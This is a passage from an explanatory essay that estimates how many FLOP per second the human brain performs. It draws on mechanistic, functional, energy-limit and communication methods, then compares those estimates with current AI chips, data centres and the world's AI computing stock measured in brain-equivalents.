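Carlsmith worked out how much arithmetic the seven-layer network needs. Its first layer connects 1,278 inputs, over a window of 35 milliseconds, to 128 channels. That takes 1,278 × 35 × 128, or about 5.7 million, multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition) for every millisecond of activity. The other six layers take 128 × 35 × 128 each, or about 3.4 million in total. The sum is 9.2 million, which Carlsmith rounded to 10 million. At a thousand milliseconds per second and two FLOP per multiply-add, one neuron needs 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, the total is 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

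The extreme value for the brain, 10^21 FLOP/s, is this total rounded to the nearest power of ten. It could still be too low, because it leaves out learning and because a faithful copy might need finer time steps or have to imitate a more detailed simulated neuron. Grace Lindsay, a computational neuroscientist, told Quanta Magazine that the study compares one model with another. Nobody can record the full relation between a real neuron's inputs and output, and the real neuron might be more complex than the simulation.

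There are more reasons to think the figure is too high. Beniaguev and colleagues call the size of their network an upper bound, because a much smaller one might exist that their training did not find. They released their data so that others could look for it. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, a later study of dendrites, reports that the accuracy of its networks almost stops improving at four layers. By Carlsmith's count, though, using four layers instead of seven would remove only 1.7 million of the original network's 9.2 million multiply-adds, because most of them are in the first layer. The later study's own network had four layers of only 40 units, yet it had 31 million parameters, against 9.2 million for the original, mainly because it used time steps of 0.2 milliseconds. The size of such a network therefore depends heavily on choices that have little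 to do with the neuron.

The integrate-and-fire example shows that a fitted network can greatly overstate the arithmetic needed. Every millisecond, the network's single unit multiplied 100 inputs at each of the last 80 milliseconds by a weight, which takes 8,000 multiply-adds, or 16,000 FLOP. The integrate-and-fire model itself needs only about 5 to 13 FLOP per millisecond, because it updates one decaying voltage, whereas the network sums the recent history again at every step. Few synapses receive a spike in any one millisecond, so most of the extra operations are multiplications by zero, which a better program could skip.

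Skipping the zeros in the large network would remove most of the first layer's computation, but the other six layers would still need about 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The calculation also treats every neuron as a large cortical pyramidal cell, but only about 16 billion neurons are in the cortex. If only those need such a network, and the program skips the zeros, the total falls to about 10^20 FLOP/s. With these corrections alone, the total is still a thousand times the high value of 10^17.

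A larger reduction might come from requiring less precise predictions. Beniaguev and colleagues predicted the voltage at the cell body and the timing of each spike to the millisecond. Carlsmith guesses that in many parts of the brain, though not all, only the rate of firing matters. He also cites a 2018 study by Ujfalussy and colleagues, who gave a simulated pyramidal cell inputs like those in a living brain. A model with one non-linear step for the entire dendritic tree predicted the cell's voltage with more than 90 per cent accuracy. (A step is non-linear if its output is not proportional to its input.) Voltage is easier to predict than spikes, but the result suggests that the random inputs in the 2020 study may not show how neurons usually behave.

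### Are human neurons more complex than rat neurons?

The 2020 study used a rat neuron, and human neurons are larger. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, a review, gives an average total dendrite length of 11.6 millimetres for human pyramidal neurons in layers 2 and 3 of the cortex, compared with 5.5 millimetres in rodents. In July 2026 the journal PNAS published a comparison of the two species by a group that included the 2020 study's three authors. The preprint, *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, by Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, describes simulations of 12 pyramidal neurons from each species, three from each of four levels of the cortex.

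This time the team kept the artificial network the same for every neuron, with three layers of 128 units, and measured how well it did. Each simulated neuron received random input for 12,000 runs of ten seconds, adjusted so that it fired about once a second. The team then converted the network's AUC into a Functional Complexity Index:

FCI = log10(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / log10(1000 × (1 − 0.9))

The denominator equals 2. An AUC of 0.999 gives an index of 0, and an AUC of 0.9 gives an index of 1. A higher index means the network made more errors.

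The human neurons averaged 0.38 and the rat neurons 0.22, and every human neuron scored higher than every rat neuron. These averages correspond to AUCs of about 0.994 for the human neurons and 0.997 for the rat neurons. The network therefore fell short of a perfect score by about twice as much for the human neurons, but the shortfall was small for both. Hugging Face's *FCI neuron TCNs*, the page where the team released the trained networks, lists an AUC above 0.99 for all 24 neurons.

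Size explained much of the difference. The total surface area of the dendrites accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in the index, and adding the length of the longest branch between two forks raised this to 81 per cent. The number of such branches predicted the index much less well. Human synapses also mattered, because their NMDA receptors let in more current and respond more sharply to voltage. Giving rat synapses only one of these properties raised the index slightly, while giving them all the human synaptic properties raised it much more. When the team gave every cell rat synapses, the human cells still scored higher on average, but by less.

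These results are limited by the simulated dendrites, which had no voltage-driven sodium or calcium channels because few models of human dendrites with such channels have been checked against experiments. The values also depend on the network used for comparison, although the ranking of the neurons stayed nearly the same when the team tested some of them with networks of other depths. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a review, compares one human and one rat neuron and finds the human cell harder to predict at every network depth.

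The index ranks neurons by how hard they are to imitate but does not estimate FLOP/s. The team used the same network design for every neuron, so a human cell's higher score does not mean that its network did more arithmetic. The score also does not show how much larger a network would have to be to predict the human cell as accurately as the rat cell. The number of layers is a poor guide to network size. The released three-layer networks take up about 59 megabytes each, or about 15 million parameters at four bytes per parameter, which is more than the seven-layer network had in 2020.

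### What it means for a neuron to match a network

Press coverage claimed more than the study measured. Steigman's press release *The Secret of Human Intelligence...* (2026) describes a human neuron as having "computational capabilities equivalent to those of a deep neural network" and gives the example of telling cats from dogs. The simulated neurons in the study received random spikes, and nobody tested whether they could recognise anything. Nautilus' *We May Owe Our Intelligence to Our Unique Neurons* (2026) called the cells "capable little computers" and invited readers to multiply by 86 billion. Nautilus' earlier *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* (2021), prompted by the 2020 result, suggested thinking of many individual neurons as deep networks.

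A deep neural network is any neural network with more than one hidden layer. The term covers both the small network in the 2026 study and the largest commercial AI systems, so comparing a neuron to a deep neural network does not mean that the neuron is as complex as a modern chatbot.

More importantly, a system does not necessarily have the abilities of a computer that can predict it. In Carlsmith's example, forecasting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but the hurricane cannot run the supercomputer's other programs. Similarly, the seven-layer network uses as much arithmetic in half a second as ResNet-152 uses to classify a picture, but this does not show that the neuron could classify one.

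Training can change every parameter of the artificial network that imitates a neuron, but according to Beniaguev and colleagues, learning in the neuron itself changes only the strengths of its synapses. These correspond to the network's input, while the later layers represent the fixed physics of the cell. A neuron with a few thousand adjustable synapses therefore cannot learn everything that a network with 9.2 million adjustable parameters can.

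### How much arithmetic a branching tree can need

Another way to estimate how much computation dendrites add is to start from their shape. Dario Amodei, who advised Carlsmith, suggested that many forms of dendritic processing amount to adding up a group of inputs and applying a non-linear step to the sum. Dendrites form a tree, which limits the number of these steps. If 1,000 inputs merge into one output, there can be at most 999 junctions where they merge. In a typical artificial network, by contrast, each unit can receive the output of every unit in the previous layer.

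Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs, allowing one FLOP for each addition and ten for each non-linear step. A simple neuron adds all its inputs and applies one non-linear step, which takes 1,010 FLOP. If the dendrites instead form ten sub-units with 100 inputs each, every sub-unit takes 100 FLOP for additions and ten for its non-linear step, or 1,100 for all ten. The cell body then adds the ten results and applies a last non-linear step, which takes another 20 FLOP and brings the total to 1,120, only 11 per cent more than for the simple neuron. Even a separate sub-unit for every input would add only about 11 times the FLOP of the simple neuron.

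This example is weak because it counts an addition for every input at every time step, even when no spike arrives. If each input receives one spike a second, 1,000 inputs together receive an average of one per millisecond, so counting additions only when spikes arrive cuts them from 1,000 FLOP to one. If the program must still compute each non-linear step every millisecond, those steps then make up nearly all the computation. The table applies Carlsmith's allowances to both ways of counting.

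| Neuron with 1,000 inputs | FLOP per millisecond, adding every input | FLOP per millisecond, adding only spikes that arrive | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons, adding only spikes that arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sub-units | 1,010 | 11 | about 10^15 |
| 10 sub-units | 1,120 | 121 | about 10^16 |
| 1,000 sub-units | 12,010 | 11,011 | about 10^18 |

When the program adds only the spikes that arrive, ten sub-units multiply the computation per neuron by 11, and 1,000 sub-units multiply it by 1,000. Dendrites could therefore push the estimate above the high value of 10^17. But even the figure in the last row is a thousandth of 10^21. With 10,000 inputs per neuron and a sub-unit for each, the total would be about 10^19.

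Real neurons probably have far fewer sub-units than inputs. *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*, an earlier modelling study, counts how many independent NMDA spikes a cell can produce at once and treats this as a lower bound on the number of sub-units. If the spikes need not be simultaneous, the study estimates roughly as many sub-units as branches. Several experts told Carlsmith that a small number of sub-units would probably be enough.

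The tree argument also has gaps. Spikes that travel back from the cell body into the dendrites let branches influence one another, and because the NMDA current is slow, a sub-unit has to keep track of past input, which may take more than ten FLOP per step. Shaul Druckmann, a neuroscientist whom Carlsmith consulted, was not persuaded that a small network of sub-units captures what dendrites do. Carlsmith thinks dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation firing decisions take. He treats the seven-layer network as a sign that neurons may be more complex than they are in simple models, but not as strong evidence on its own.

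### Experiments that could settle the question

Beniaguev and colleagues proposed teaching a single pyramidal neuron a task that a seven-layer network can do, such as classifying handwritten digits or sequences of sounds. Carlsmith agrees that success at a task thought to require a very large network would be strong evidence that simple models leave out much of what a neuron can do. Paul Christiano was very sceptical that one cortical neuron could classify digits.

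To learn anything about computing power from the test, researchers would need to compare the living cell with model neurons. They could train a model that simply adds its inputs and another with ten sub-units on the same task, with the same inputs. If the ten-sub-unit model did as well as the living cell, the cell's success would be no reason to budget 10^10 FLOP/s for it. If the living cell failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the experimenters might have trained it badly.

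The test is easier to run on a simulated neuron than on a real one. In a dish, experimenters can activate individual synapses one after another by releasing neurotransmitter next to them, but they cannot yet send arbitrary patterns of input to thousands of synapses. In a living brain, they cannot reliably record all the inputs a neuron receives.

Artificial networks offer a more practical test. Idan Segev, who co-wrote both studies, wants AI developers to replace each simple unit in their networks with a small deep network that behaves like a neuron. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Quanta Magazine that it is an open question whether this would bring any computational advantage. If such networks learned more than ordinary ones using the same number of FLOP, that would suggest dendrites do something that simple units need more computation to match. If they did no better, there would be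 less reason to think that matching the brain's abilities requires copying its dendrites in detail.

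## What do estimates that do not count neurons say?

The mechanistic range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and the 10^21 that the most complex neuron model implies, depend on how much of a cell's biology a program has to copy. Three other methods are meant to avoid that question. The functional method starts from a program that already does the job of one part of the brain. The limit method starts from the brain's energy supply and the physics of computing, and the communication method starts from the volume of signals sent within the brain.

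### Scaling up from the retina

The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, suits the functional method because neuroscientists understand it unusually well and robots need programs that do similar work. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, based a well-known estimate on it. About a million nerve fibres run from the retina to the rest of the brain. Each carries information about one patch of the image, showing either a difference in light across space (an edge) or a change over time (motion). Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement, and the retina handles about ten images a second. Matching it therefore takes:

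1,000,000 fibres × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so at the same rate of computing per unit of volume, the whole brain would perform 10^14 instructions per second. The difference between an instruction and a FLOP is small by the standards of these estimates. For a brain with 10^11 neurons, this is only 1,000 instructions per second per neuron, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His estimate was for efficient programs that reproduce the combined work of about a thousand neurons at a time.

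Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina anticipates the path of moving objects, adapts to changes in light, responds when an expected flash fails to appear, and suppresses vision during rapid eye movements. Newer models try to reproduce the retina's actual output, whatever its purpose. In 2019, Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a network to predict the spikes of a salamander's ganglion cells, the neurons whose fibres leave the eye. The network needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP to predict one second of one cell's output, but most of that is used to process the image, and many cells can share the result. Carlsmith assumed that 2,500 cells share it, one for each pixel of the network's small input image. On that assumption, the network needs about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell, or 10^13 FLOP/s for a million cells. If only about ten cells shared the network, as in a typical experiment, the whole retina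 would need about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

Batty and colleagues' 2017 model of primate ganglion cells takes about 10^8 FLOP/s to run. Running a separate copy for every ganglion cell in the retina would take about 10^14 FLOP/s. The table shows the whole-brain estimates Carlsmith gets by scaling up each of these retina figures in different ways.

| Basis for scaling | Brain compared with retina | From Moravec's 10^9 | From the salamander model's 10^13 | From the primate model's 10^14 |
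|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |

The choice of retina model affects the estimate even more than the choice of scale. The two networks give much higher figures than Moravec's program, but they may be much larger than necessary. The salamander network uses 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s on an image of 2,500 pixels. An image-recognition network that takes in about 150,000 values ten times a second uses half as much, and it probably does some of what the retina does, such as detecting edges, and much that the retina doesn't.

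Anders Sandberg objected in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998) that the retina may be a poor guide to the brain, because it is flat and highly specialised while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He preferred to scale by the number of neurons and concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten to a hundred times too small. But scaling by neurons lowers the estimate. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and multiplying Moravec's 10^9 for the retina by those factors gives 10^12 to 10^13, which is less than his 10^14 for the brain.

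Moravec replied that volume is the better guide. Two small neurons use about as much energy and material as one neuron of twice the size, so evolution should have maximised computing per unit of volume, however many cells that took. He accepted that his estimate could be too high or too low. Vision is so important, and the retina has to be so thin, that evolution may have packed computing more densely into it than into ordinary brain tissue. But the rest of the brain, unlike the retina, does not have to be transparent, which may have allowed better designs. The retina also probably changes less with experience than the rest of the brain, so an estimate based on the retina may leave out much of the computation needed for learning.

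### Vision, speech and translation

One estimate compares the visual cortex, which receives signals from the retina, with EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network. The network needs about 10^9 FLOP to sort a picture into one of 1,000 categories. The right category is among its five best guesses about 95 per cent of the time, roughly what a person scored on the same test. People can recognise about ten images a second, and the network would need about 10^10 FLOP/s to match that speed.

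Scaling this up to the whole brain requires knowing what share of the brain's capacity the task uses and how much more computation a network would need to match people fully at recognising images. Carlsmith had to guess both. In his middle estimate, full human performance takes 100 times as much computation, or 10^12 FLOP/s, and the task uses 1 per cent of the visual cortex. The visual cortex has perhaps 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons, so the task uses 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the brain. Dividing 10^12 by those shares gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. His other guesses give totals from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17.

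There is some evidence that image-recognition networks and the visual cortex do similar things. The networks contain units that detect edges and curves, as some neurons in the visual cortex do. In a 2019 study of monkeys, Cadena and colleagues used a network trained on image recognition to predict firing in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process images. The network explained 51.6 per cent of the variation in firing that was attributable to the image, slightly more than a network trained directly on the recordings did.

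But that leaves out everything these neurons do that has little to do with the image. The team recorded from 307 neurons, and the picture accounted for more than 15 per cent of the variation in firing in only about half of them. In mice, neurons in the same area also respond to the animal's own movements. This makes it hard to say what share of the visual cortex an image classifier replaces. Carlsmith compares this to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates, a question to which even "at least a millionth" may not be a sensible answer.

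The networks in this comparison also did worse than people at the task itself. Barbu and colleagues found in 2019 that the networks' performance dropped by 40 to 45 per cent on a new set of real-world images. And people do more than name the main object in a picture. A network that also locates several objects needs about 300 times as many FLOP per image as EfficientNet-B2, so basing the estimate on that task could raise it by a factor of several hundred.

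Eric Drexler made similar comparisons for language in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Baidu's speech-recognition program Deep Speech 2 needed about 10^9 FLOP/s to transcribe speech as fast as people talk. Drexler assumed that people use more than 0.1 per cent of the brain for this, which implies less than 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Google's translation system needed about 10^11 FLOP/s to translate one sentence a second. Drexler assumed that people use 1 per cent of the brain for translation, which implies 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain. AI Impacts quotes his conclusion that machines running at around 10^15 FLOP/s "exceed the basic functional capacity of the human brain".

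Drexler's shares are guesses, but his conclusion leaves a lot of room for error. Even if translation used only 0.01 per cent of the brain, the estimate would be 10^15. A more serious doubt is whether the programs do everything the brain does when it performs the same task. A person who translates a sentence can usually also explain it, notice that it is false or remember it next week, but the translation system only produced a translation. If a program needed to be a thousand times larger to do all of that, Drexler's calculation would give 10^16.

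Carlsmith gives the functional method less weight than the mechanistic one, but he takes the visual-cortex figures as weak evidence that an upper value of 10^17 is not much too low. A far higher value would require assuming that EfficientNet-B2 uses only about a thousandth of the FLOP needed to match 1 per cent of the primary visual cortex.

### The least energy a computation can use

The limit method uses Landauer's principle, which the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961. It sets a minimum on the energy that a computer must release as heat when it erases information. A bit is a piece of information with two possible values, such as 0 and 1. Erasing it means putting it into one fixed state, say 0, whichever value it had before. Two possible states become one, which lowers the memory's entropy, a measure of how many arrangements its parts could be in. The second law of thermodynamics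 does not allow total entropy to fall, so the entropy of the surroundings has to rise by at least as much, and the computer raises it by releasing heat. The minimum energy per bit is:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, E is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so the most it could erase is:

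20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second

Sandberg's *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (2016) gives a higher limit, 1.6 × 10^22, because it uses only 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit. The formula gives that value if one takes the base-10 logarithm of 2 instead of the natural logarithm, so 7 × 10^21 is the better figure. Even this is generous, since by loose estimates about 40 per cent of the brain's energy goes on upkeep such as making proteins.

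The number of FLOP this allows depends on how many bits each one erases. A standard 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so it erases at least 8 bits unless the computer saves an input. Real circuits also erase intermediate results. By one estimate, the most efficient current digital multiplier design erases 512 bits in an 8-bit multiplication.

| Bits erased per FLOP | Limit for an ordinary computer using 20 watts at body temperature |
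|---|---|
| 1 | 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s |
| 8 | about 10^21 FLOP/s |
| 512 | about 10^19 FLOP/s |

These figures would also limit the brain if it worked by performing standard FLOP, but nobody knows whether it does. In the bridge analogy, erased bits are like mortar. If every brick needs a pound of mortar, the mortar in the existing bridge shows how many bricks are enough to build a similar one. This works only if the existing bridge is brick, because a steel bridge may have needed very little mortar.

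A computer can, in principle, do a great deal of computation while erasing very little, if it uses reversible operations, which keep enough information to reconstruct their inputs. Multiplication, for example, becomes reversible if the computer saves one of the two numbers. A brain that relied on such operations could stay within Landauer's limit while doing something that takes many FLOP to reproduce. To turn the limit into a bound on FLOP/s, one has to argue that the brain's smallest useful operation erases at least one bit, or uses at least as much energy as erasing one would, and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce that operation. Two of the experts Carlsmith consulted, Jared Kaplan and Jess Riedel, seemed to expect something like this. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, thought it possible that some of the brain's computing is close to reversible.

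Reversible hardware is extremely hard to build, and the brain looks like a poor candidate for it because it is warm and noisy and depends on diffusion, which increases entropy. Its known signals also use far more energy than the minimum needed to erase one bit. A typical spike in the cortex dissipates at least ten billion times that minimum. A single molecule of ATP releases roughly 36 times the minimum, and the brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 molecules a second. If every useful operation takes at least one molecule, and one FLOP can replace it, then 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain. Paul Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten molecules to do as much computing as one FLOP, which lowers the figure to 2 × 10^19.

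Sandberg compared the limit with an estimate of how much information neurons lose. In one simple model, a network loses about one bit each time a neuron spikes. If 10^11 neurons each fire once a second, they lose about 10^11 bits a second, tens of billions of times fewer than the brain's energy would allow. He suggests thinking of each spike as roughly one irreversible yes-or-no decision. The estimate suggests that the brain operates nowhere near the physical limit, but it doesn't show how many FLOP it takes to work out what each decision should be.

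The arguments from spikes and ATP are more convincing than Landauer's principle alone, but they depend on how the brain's parts use energy, not just on its 20-watt total. Carlsmith makes the same point. He thinks it very unlikely that more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is required, mainly because the experts who made such arguments were confident in them.

Dividing the brain's energy supply by the energy used by a real signal gives a much lower estimate. Sandberg describes a 1989 calculation of this kind by Ralph Merkle. In axons with an insulating sheath, signals jump between gaps in the insulation, and Merkle estimated that each jump uses 5 × 10^-15 joules. With 10 watts available, the brain could power 2 × 10^15 jumps a second. Merkle took this to be about the number of operations at synapses and arrived at 10^13 to 10^16 operations a second. His result agrees well with the mechanistic range,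 but it is based on how many signals the brain has the energy to send, which gives little indication of how much arithmetic each signal is equivalent to.

### From signal traffic to arithmetic

It is easier to estimate how much the brain communicates than how much it computes, because spikes seem to carry most of its long-distance messages and researchers can roughly count them. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) uses traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure from a test of how fast a computer can explore a large random network by following the links, or edges, between points.

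A brain cannot run the test, so AI Impacts treats neurons as the points and synapses as the links. Each spike that reaches a synapse counts as following one link. The estimate uses 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and average firing rates that work out to 0.1 to 2 spikes a second. Multiplying the two low values, then the two high values, gives a range of 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS.

To convert this into FLOP/s, AI Impacts looked at eight supercomputers that had results for both measures. The median ratio was 1.9 billion TEPS for every 10^12 FLOP/s, or about 530 FLOP for each link followed. If the brain has the same ratio, it performs about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

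This method still relies on counting events in the brain. Its traffic figure is a count of spikes at synapses, as in the mechanistic method, and the conversion in effect allows 530 FLOP per spike. That is about five times Carlsmith's maximum for a spike's immediate effect, and it comes from the design of supercomputers, not from biology. If engineers had given those machines twice as much arithmetic hardware and the same connections, the estimate for the brain would have doubled. AI Impacts says it has not investigated how similar the ratio is in brains.

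The traffic figure compares the brain with a test network whose points have an average of 32 links each, while AI Impacts estimates that a neuron has 3,600 to 6,400. AI Impacts expects this difference to matter little, because the time a search takes depends mainly on the total number of links in the network. A computer can also explore many different networks, whereas a brain sends signals only along its own connections, so a computer and a brain with equal TEPS are not necessarily equally flexible.

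In 1998, Moravec made a similar argument based on memory capacity. Throughout the history of computing, machines had typically had about one byte of memory for each instruction per second. If each of the brain's 10^14 synapses stores one byte, that ratio gives 10^14 instructions per second, which matches his estimate from the retina. He noted that some specialised machines, such as video processors, had far more speed per byte. The V100 graphics chip has about 3 × 10^10 bytes of memory and performs 10^14 FLOP/s, or roughly 3,000 FLOP/s per byte. At that ratio, the same synapses imply 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Because the result depends on the hardware used to set the ratio, its agreement with the retina estimate was partly due to when he made the comparison.

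Paul Christiano's comparison with the same chip, the V100, points to a lower figure. He estimated that the brain sends about 10^11 bytes a second between nearby neurons and 10^9 across longer distances. The V100 can move 10^12 bytes a second to and from its memory and 3 × 10^11 to other chips. If the chip is better than the brain at communication, it is reasonable to guess, without other evidence, that it is at least as good at arithmetic, so 10^14 FLOP/s or less would match the brain. Other evidence weakens that guess, since storing a byte for every synapse would take thousands of V100s. Carlsmith did not check Christiano's communication figures and gives them little weight.

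### How much is probably enough

The three methods give figures from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Most figures above 10^17 come from models of the retina that may be far larger than necessary, or from a physical limit that the brain probably does not approach. The figures below 10^13 come from programs that do less than the tissue they stand in for. Most of the rest fall within the mechanistic range. This supports that range only modestly, because the communication method reuses the mechanistic method's count of spikes, and Carlsmith says that one of his guesses for the visual cortex came "out of thin air".

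Overall, he judges that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and he puts the probability that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10 per cent. These are subjective probabilities, based mainly on the mechanistic method and on what the experts told him. He finds the reasons to expect a lower requirement stronger than the reasons to expect a higher one, though he adds that showing an amount is enough is generally easier than showing it is necessary. He also warns that the experts were not a representative sample and may have leaned towards low estimates.

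Neuroscientists have not reached a consensus on how much computation the brain performs. The published estimates that AI Impacts collected run from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. AI forecasters disagree just as widely about how much computation artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human abilities, would need. The essay *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues that the brain's computation is a good upper bound. It also describes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that the requirement is very small, and a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that it is orders of magnitude above the essay's own figure.

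No single number can represent this much disagreement, so the comparisons that follow use four.

| Working value | FLOP/s | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10^13 | One FLOP per spike at a synapse, with the fewest synapses and slowest firing |
| Central | 10^15 | Carlsmith's estimate of what is more likely than not enough |
| High | 10^17 | 100 FLOP per spike at a synapse, with the most synapses and fastest firing, or a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron |
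| Extreme | 10^21 | A seven-layer network for every neuron, and about the most 8-bit FLOP/s an ordinary computer could perform on the brain's power |

The low and high values differ by a factor of 10,000. A machine faster than the high value has enough arithmetic speed on nearly every estimate that Carlsmith finds plausible. If its speed falls between the two, whether it is fast enough depends on how much detail a model of the brain has to include, which neuroscientists have not settled.

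## How much computing power does AI have now, measured in brains?

A machine's speed in brain-equivalents is its FLOP/s divided by one of the four working values for the brain. A machine at five brain-equivalents can do five times as much arithmetic per second as a brain does under that estimate. It does not necessarily have the abilities of five people, or even of one.

### From one chip to the world's stock

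The research group Epoch AI measures AI computing power in H100-equivalents. The H100 is a chip released in 2022 by Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's speed as 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, or about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. A chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents.

This speed is for 8-bit numbers. Carlsmith guessed that 8 bits would be precise enough to model what synapses do, and according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, major AI companies now widely use 8-bit numbers to train and run models. The speed is also a peak, which the chip reaches only if its circuits never wait for data, and Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy for real performance. But it excludes the higher speeds that chipmakers quote for calculations in which a chip can skip some zeros.

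Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips, from its current Blackwell family, each perform at about 2.5 H100-equivalents, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). That is 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Google's TPUv7 is slightly slower, at 2.3 H100-equivalents, and Huawei's Ascend 910C performs at about 0.76. Nvidia has started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had not recorded any Rubin sales by July 2026, according to Epoch AI.

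The largest AI data centre is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI projected that it would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, and the comparison Cottier and Bye published in November implies about the same number. That is a peak speed of 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. If chips start operating three months after they are sold, about 16 million were running by then, with a combined peak of 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. That is about three times the top of the range that Sharma calculated from electricity use in 2024, and growth since then could explain the difference. Epoch AI's sales data cover only the five main designers of AI chips, so they leave out the ordinary processors in phones, laptops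 and servers.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the running stock also grew 2.6-fold during 2026, it would reach about 42 million H100-equivalents, or 8 × 10^22 FLOP/s, by the end of the year.

| Hardware | Peak 8-bit FLOP/s | Brains at the low value (10^13) | Central (10^15) | High (10^17) | Extreme (10^21) |
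|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Blackwell chip | 5 × 10^15 | 500 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.000005 |
| Colossus 2 | 2.2 × 10^21 | 220 million | 2.2 million | 22,000 | 2.2 |
| AI chips running worldwide, end of 2025 | 3.2 × 10^22 | 3.2 billion | 32 million | 320,000 | 32 |
| AI chips running worldwide, end of 2026 (extrapolated) | 8 × 10^22 | 8 billion | 80 million | 800,000 | 80 |

### Where the ranking flips

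A single Blackwell chip is faster than a brain at the low and central values for the brain's speed, but slower at the high and extreme values. The two are equally fast if the brain runs at 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is well inside the range that Carlsmith finds plausible. Matching the high value takes about 20 chips, and matching the extreme value about 200,000.

Colossus 2 has more computing power than one brain at all four values, but only 2.2 times as much at the extreme value. At that value, it would fall below one brain if its chips achieved less than about 46 per cent of their peak speed. The world's stock is well above one brain even at the extreme value.

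Achieved speed also matters for a single chip. A Blackwell chip running at less than a fifth of its peak would fall below the central value, and slow data movement can hold a chip to a small fraction of its peak. Number precision matters less. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives the rough rule that halving the precision doubles the speed, so a Blackwell chip would do about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 10^16 with 4-bit numbers, both still between the central and high values. The hardware estimates are also uncertain, typically by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, but this is far less than the uncertainty about the brain.

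Single chips passed the central value of 10^15 FLOP/s only recently. The V100, which Carlsmith used for comparison in 2020, runs at about 10^14 FLOP/s. Nvidia's next flagship, the A100 of 2020, runs at roughly 6 × 10^14, based on Epoch AI's estimate that it equals about a third of an H100. The H100, which cost $34,000, was the first Nvidia flagship to exceed the central value, at 2 × 10^15. Speed per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. At that pace, one chip would reach the high value a little over six years after Blackwell. It may take longer, because part of the past growth came from using less precise numbers, and developers have little room left to reduce precision further.

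### All the world's computers against one brain

A widely reported study, Hilbert and López's *The world's technological capacity to store, communicate, and compute information* (2011), estimated how much information the world's technology could handle from 1986 to 2007. By 2007, general-purpose computers could together carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions a second. Hilbert and López described this total as "in the same ballpark area as the maximum number of nerve impulses" that one brain executes in a second, as quoted in Popular Science's *All the Digital Data In the World Is Equivalent to One Human Brain*.

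Press coverage changed the meaning. USC Today, a University of Southern California news site, left out the word "maximum". The Popular Science headline replaced instructions per second with stored data. In the study, the world's stored data came to 295 trillion megabytes, or about 3 × 10^20 bytes. If each of the brain's 10^15 synapses holds one byte, the world's devices stored about 300,000 times as much as one brain.

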